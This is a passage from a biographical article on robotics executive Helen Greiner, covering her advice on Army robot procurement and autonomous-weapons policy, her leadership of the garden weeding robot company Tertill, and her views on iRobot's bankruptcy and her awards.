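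A new exemption from senior review may matter more. It covers supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles, provided they fire only at equipment, not people. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this made it easier to develop an armed robot dog. The exemption also fits poorly with one of Greiner's reasons for valuing robots, which was that they could wait to fire until the enemy had shot first.

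On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its policy directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with concerns about a rushed revision. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new rules sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgment over force.

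The deadline passed in early September. No replacement appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 requirements are the best guide to current policy. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that even the term "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international talks have not produced an agreed definition either.

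### How she thought the Army should buy robots

Greiner advised the Army to buy robots in successive generations. It would develop a design, give it to a few units, test and upgrade it, then buy more and repeat the process. She thought this more likely to succeed than a single large development effort. She quoted General Rick Lynch, who had said, "If you are not fielding, you are failing." Military & Aerospace Electronics later attributed the line to her.

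Regular orders would also help companies survive the "valley of death", the industry's term for the gap between a working prototype and steady sales. Greiner knew the problem from CyPhy, whose first Army order on record was for a single system. She asked the Army to commit to its forecasts of how many robots it would buy and to keep production lines running. She also wanted it to choose bids by best value instead of lowest price, and to consider whether a bidder had delivered similar products before. Considering past deliveries would reduce the risk of failure, but it favours established firms over the start-ups she wanted to help.

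Her other main proposal was a family of robots with shared parts and software. Sharing would cut maintenance costs, make testing easier and let the Army reuse technology from one robot in another. Small companies could build one good component without building a whole robot. The standards she suggested included Ethernet or USB-C connections and ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, free software that links a robot's sensors, motors and programs. She quoted the head of Open Robotics, which develops ROS, on why the first version couldn't pass the quality checks for safety-critical products. She was not impartial about ROS, since she had served on the board of the Open Source Robotics Foundation, according to the NDIA programme.

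Greiner saw that common standards could also hold robots back. She would allow exceptions for good reasons, protect companies' "secret sauce", and reject shared software that made a robot respond too slowly.

In August she added common controllers and interchangeable payloads to the list. With a common controller, a soldier could learn one set of controls for several robots. She preferred passive sensors for stealth and wanted vehicles with electronic steering and brakes, which a computer can operate directly. She told companies they could get started without winning a program of record, which is a purchase programme with its own approved line in the budget. They could also seek small-business grants, DARPA projects or contracts through industry consortia like the one she had led.

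She expected much of the technology to come from civilian products. According to NDIA's *Robotics keynote speaker talks consumer applications in military areas*, she had discussed adapting them for military use on the television programme *Government Matters* before the April conference. Her slides pair the on-road autonomy of self-driving cars with the off-road autonomy of robotic combat vehicles, hobby drones with small military ones, and delivery drones with the supply of scattered units. Many cheap commercial drones are Chinese, which is one difficulty. In August she also talked about reducing dependence on Chinese technology, in Defense & Aerospace Report's *US Army's Greiner on Changing Role of Autonomy, National Security Concerns*.

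### The programmes she named

The slides list several Army programmes as "great opportunities", including the Short Range Reconnaissance drone, the Soldier Borne Sensor and the Robotic Combat Vehicle. Other people ran these programmes, including Lieutenant Colonel Jon St. John, the Robotic Combat Vehicle's product lead, who spoke at the same conference. No public evidence links Greiner to what later happened to any of the three. Their last clear milestones date from 2025 or earlier, so their exact status in December 2026 is uncertain.

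The Short Range Reconnaissance drone is a small quadcopter that lets a platoon see over the next hill. The Army chose a Skydio model in 2022 and a Red Cat model for the next round in 2024, so it bought the drone in successive generations, as Greiner had recommended.

The Soldier Borne Sensor is even smaller, a pocket-sized aircraft that a squad can use for scouting. The Army had chosen FLIR's Black Hornet, a tiny helicopter, before Greiner's keynote. The Black Hornet serves much the same purpose as CyPhy's Pocket Flyer but flies without a cable.

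The Robotic Combat Vehicle did worst of the three. It was meant to be an unmanned armoured vehicle that would go ahead of crewed ones, and it came closest to the robot in Greiner's argument, which could approach the enemy and shoot second. The Army dropped its plans to buy it in 2025, when cheap drones had made such an expensive vehicle hard to justify, and began looking for cheaper vehicles.

The Pentagon is now reorganising how it buys and uses all such machines. It plans to bring its scattered drone efforts under an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to begin operating by October 1, 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The plan calls for cheap unmanned systems in large numbers and for new military careers in robotics. Congress must authorise the new command, but according to the memo, Hegseth could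 delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

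## Tertill, later posts and honors

After advising the Army on combat robots, Greiner returned to working on household robots. Tertill Corporation of North Billerica, Massachusetts, named her chief executive and chairman on September 29, 2020, according to The Robot Report's *Suppliers* page. The company had previously operated as Franklin Robotics. Its main product, also called Tertill (pronounced "turtle"), was a solar-powered robot that weeded vegetable and flower gardens.

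Joe Jones, the main designer of the Roomba, had started the company in 2015. By 2016 he had a prototype, and MIT Technology Review (2016) reported a planned price of $250. A Kickstarter campaign in 2017 raised more than $250,000 from over 1,000 backers, according to Robohub's *Tertill*. Tertill went on sale, unlike CyPhy's LVL 1 drone, which had raised far more. Husqvarna, the Swedish maker of garden machinery, bought a minority stake in the company. When Greiner took over, the company had a working machine and needed more buyers for it.

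### How the robot weeds

Tertill distinguishes crops from weeds by height, whereas some farm robots photograph plants and use trained software to recognise the crop. If a plant is tall enough to touch the sensors on the robot's front, Tertill treats it as a crop and turns away. A spinning nylon line cuts down any shoot short enough to pass underneath. *I, Growbot*, an article in Dell's magazine, puts the dividing line at about an inch (2.5 centimetres). The sensors are capacitive, meaning they detect the small change a nearby object makes in an electric field.

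The trimmer leaves the root in the soil, so a weed can grow back, but each new shoot uses up some of the plant's reserves. The wheels churn the top layer of soil so that fewer new weeds sprout. They also lean at a steep angle. *A Robot to Weed Your Garden*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, explains that this puts the points of support at the edge of the 21-centimetre body. This makes the robot harder to tip over and keeps the wheels clear of the trimmer.

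The robot weeds for two to five minutes at a time, totaling one or two hours a day. That can be enough because it stays in the garden from spring to autumn and can reach most weeds while they are still short.

The height rule can fail with young vegetables and tall weeds. A young vegetable is as short as a weed, so the gardener has to protect it with a metal guard that the robot detects and avoids, pushed into the soil beside the plant. The robot treats a tall enough weed as a crop and leaves it alone, so buyers had to start with a weed-free plot. Make's *Tertill Garden Weeding Robot* lists the other conditions: a border at least four inches high, a foot between plants or rows, fairly smooth ground and a slope of less than seven degrees. One robot could look after 200 square feet (19 square metres).

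Like the early Roomba, Tertill uses cheap sensors and simple rules. The credit for this design belongs to Jones and his colleagues, since Robohub described the same height rule and seedling guards in 2017, three years before Greiner joined. Dell's account instead says that Greiner created the device by drawing on her iRobot experience.

Evidence on how well the robot worked is mixed. The company advertised that Cornell's agriculture school had proved it as effective as hand weeding. OPE Reviews' *Tertill Solar-Powered Robotic Garden Weeder* says it "actually works pretty well", but the testers, who were in Florida, eventually threw their robots away and went back to weeding by hand. They suggested that owners might have better luck if they didn't leave the machine outside all the time, but staying outdoors all season was one of its main selling points.

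### Weak sales and a merger

Greiner aimed the robot at vegetable gardeners who disliked both weeding and herbicides. Tertill's *Press* page advertised 600 per cent growth in a year, during the gardening boom of the COVID-19 pandemic, but it gives no sales figures, and a small company can grow that fast from very few sales. The company also added a subscription that combined a soil test, fertiliser deliveries and a smartphone app.

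Greiner also saw a market in small organic farms. She told Dell that a farmer could try one robot for $349 instead of risking $20,000 on a large machine. Her argument was good only for a trial, because weeding a whole farm would take about 218 Tertills per acre, costing some $76,000. For $20,000, a farmer could buy enough to weed about a quarter of an acre.

*Tertill, maker of home weeding robot, merges with Harvest Automation* (Crowe, 2023) reported on June 7, 2023, that Tertill had merged with Harvest Automation, a company in the same office building. Jones had also co-founded Harvest, in 2007, and had remained an adviser after he left. Harvest makes the HV-100, a robot that moves potted plants around nurseries. The combined company had a dozen employees and kept the Harvest name and its chief executive, Charles Grinnell. Greiner stepped down as Tertill's chief executive after less than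 three years but stayed as a board member and special adviser. The companies didn't disclose the terms of the merger.

Crowe wrote that Tertill "seemingly" hadn't sold as well as the company expected. Grinnell said the company had been looking to move from consumer robots to commercial farming, which suggests that its managers had also lost confidence in the home market. Tertill's requirements probably limited its appeal. Roomba owners could put the robot down in an ordinary room, but Tertill owners might first have to build a border, space out the plants and clear the weeds. Tertill also cost $349, which was $100 more than Jones had planned in 2016.

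At the merger, the new company said it would continue to develop both robots, but it has since dropped Tertill. A copy of the shop listing, reach.dog's *Tertill Weeding Robot (Final Sales)*, offered the last units for $75, with no support or returns. The company had stopped making the robot by March 2026, but the exact date is unclear.

In June 2026, Harvest Automation's home page, *Smarter Harvests*, promoted only the HV-100 and listed more than 200 deployed. Grinnell had counted about 200 in operation in 2023, so the business doesn't seem to have grown much. He had also described a low-cost, "farm tough" robot that was about to enter wider field trials. That robot was one of the main reasons for the merger, but the home page doesn't mention it.

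### Later posts

While she was still running Tertill, Greiner became an adviser to Cybernetix Ventures, a Boston investment firm that backs young robotics companies. *Cybernetix Ventures Launches $50M Fund for Robotics, Automation, and AI Startups* (Demaitre, 2022) listed her as one of seven members of the firm's advisory board. Fady Saad, one of the firm's two general partners, said that most investors avoid robotics companies that don't yet have much revenue, and he promised start-ups investors who understood their problems. Greiner had blamed impatient investors for CyPhy's failure and had told founders to look for backers similar to those Saad described. The fund concentrated on manufacturing, logistics, construction and healthcare, which left out home robots like the Roomba and Tertill.

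No reliable public source confirms that Greiner held either her advisory post at Cybernetix or her role at Harvest Automation in 2025 or 2026. F4 Fund's *Cybernetix Ventures Research*, an investor directory entry from no later than April 2026, still lists her as an adviser to Cybernetix. But it also lists her as Tertill's chief executive, a job she had left almost three years earlier, so the entry is probably out of date. The best evidence for her role at Harvest Automation is still the 2023 merger report.

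### iRobot's bankruptcy

According to Rogelberg (2025), in *‘It’s a cage match’*, iRobot's revenue peaked at nearly $1.6 billion in 2021. Amazon agreed to buy the company for $1.7 billion the next year, but the two abandoned the deal in January 2024 after the European Union and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) argued that Amazon could use its shopping site to hold back rival robot makers. In December 2025 iRobot filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a court-supervised reorganisation, and ownership passed to Picea, its Shenzhen-based lender and main manufacturer.

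Greiner had left her job at iRobot 17 years before the bankruptcy. She posted a list headed "What went wrong with iRobot", which Crowe (2025) reprinted unedited in *Robotics industry reacts to iRobot's bankruptcy*. She blamed "regulatory overreach" by the EU and former FTC chair Lina Khan for stopping the Amazon deal. She also blamed tariffs on goods from China and Vietnam, and wrote that making complex, low-cost consumer products in the United States was impossible. Her third cause was Chinese innovation, especially the cheap lidar sensor for mapping rooms. She also criticized two of iRobot's own decisions, calling its taking on debt "crazy" and its share buybacks "financial games" that used up money for innovation.

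Colin Angle, who ran iRobot until early 2024, agreed with her about the Amazon deal. He wrote that innovation can fail "when the path to scale is removed". Both also blamed Chinese competition, but Greiner credited the competitors with a technical advance, while Angle put more weight on unfair conditions. He told the *Hard Fork* podcast that iRobot had briefly led the Chinese market before the government favoured domestic companies, which could then grow at home and compete abroad. He admitted that iRobot had fallen behind on mopping. In the public comments quoted by Crowe and Rogelberg, he didn't mention the debt or the share purchases.

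That omission matters because Angle was chief executive for most of the company's history, so he shares responsibility for its financial decisions. Bob Little, a robotics executive at the components maker Novanta, put iRobot's share purchases at more than $400 million in total, nearly a quarter of Amazon's offer. The debt also mattered, because the company ended up in the hands of its lender. A protected Chinese market helps explain how rivals grew so large and sold so cheaply, but it doesn't explain why iRobot was late with features customers wanted. Greiner's account is more complete because it covers the company's own mistakes as well as outside pressures. She also had less reason than Angle to defend the company's decisions.

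Her proposed remedy is less convincing. Greiner called Chinese ownership the worst outcome for American leadership in robotics and wrote that "in a sane world" the US government would buy iRobot's stock and make its debt long-term. This might have kept its patents and engineering under American control. But if such robots can't be made in the United States, as she argued in the same post, a government-owned iRobot would still have needed foreign factories and paid the tariffs. She also pointed to the company's sales of more than $500 million, which newer robot companies would envy but which were only about a third of their 2021 peak.

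She later told Bloomberg she was "heartbroken" and found the lack of public reaction "bizarre", according to Vacuum Wars' *Inside iRobot’s Sale*. She had been concerned about Chinese technology since at least 2019, when she was at the Army and talked about reducing dependence on it.

iRobot has continued to release Roombas under its new owner. In July 2026 it launched five new models in the United States. *iRobot Debuts Five Self-Emptying Roombas, Most Under $1,000* (Davis, 2026) described the launch as the company's first sign of life there since the bankruptcy. The most expensive model costs $1,000 and has lidar. In September iRobot (2026) announced the Roomba Duo, its first robot vacuum made up of two units.

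### Awards and public roles

Greiner's main awards and appointments fall into several groups:

| Field | Award or appointment | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Member of the National Academy of Engineering | 2013 |
| Business | Ernst & Young New England Entrepreneur of the Year, with Angle | 2003 |
| Business | *Good Housekeeping* Entrepreneur of the Year | 2005 |
| Unmanned vehicles | Pioneer Award, Association for Unmanned Vehicle Systems International | 2006 |
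| Women in technology | Women in Technology International Hall of Fame | 2007 |
| Women in technology | Anita Borg Institute Women of Vision Award, for innovation | 2008 |
| Public roles | World Economic Forum Global Leader of Tomorrow | 2000 |
| Public roles | Presidential Ambassador for Global Entrepreneurship | 2014 |
| Honorary degrees | Worcester Polytechnic Institute | 2009 |
| Honorary degrees | Clarkson University | 2017 |

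The National Academy of Engineering elected her for "leadership in the design, development, and application of practical robots". The citation mentions leadership but not invention, which fits the evidence about the Roomba. Most of her other awards date from her years at iRobot.

President Obama and Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker made Greiner an ambassador for entrepreneurship in 2014. Her main project in that role was using robots to interest young people in engineering and in starting companies. According to the US Commerce Department, this included speeches at a 2015 congress for future science leaders and at the 2016 championships of Botball, a student robotics contest. The department's profile also lists her as a trustee of Boston's Museum of Science, an adviser to Worcester Polytechnic Institute and a former trustee of MIT. The profile dates from October 2016, so her current posts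 may differ.

Greiner also won the DEMO God Award, given to the best presenters at DEMO, a conference where companies presented new products. Accounts often date the award to 2014, but a 2004 interview with her already mentions it. The Commerce Department and Pransky both list a DEMO Lifetime Achievement Award too, without dating either prize. The 2014 date may belong to the Lifetime Achievement Award, or she may have won the DEMO God Award twice.
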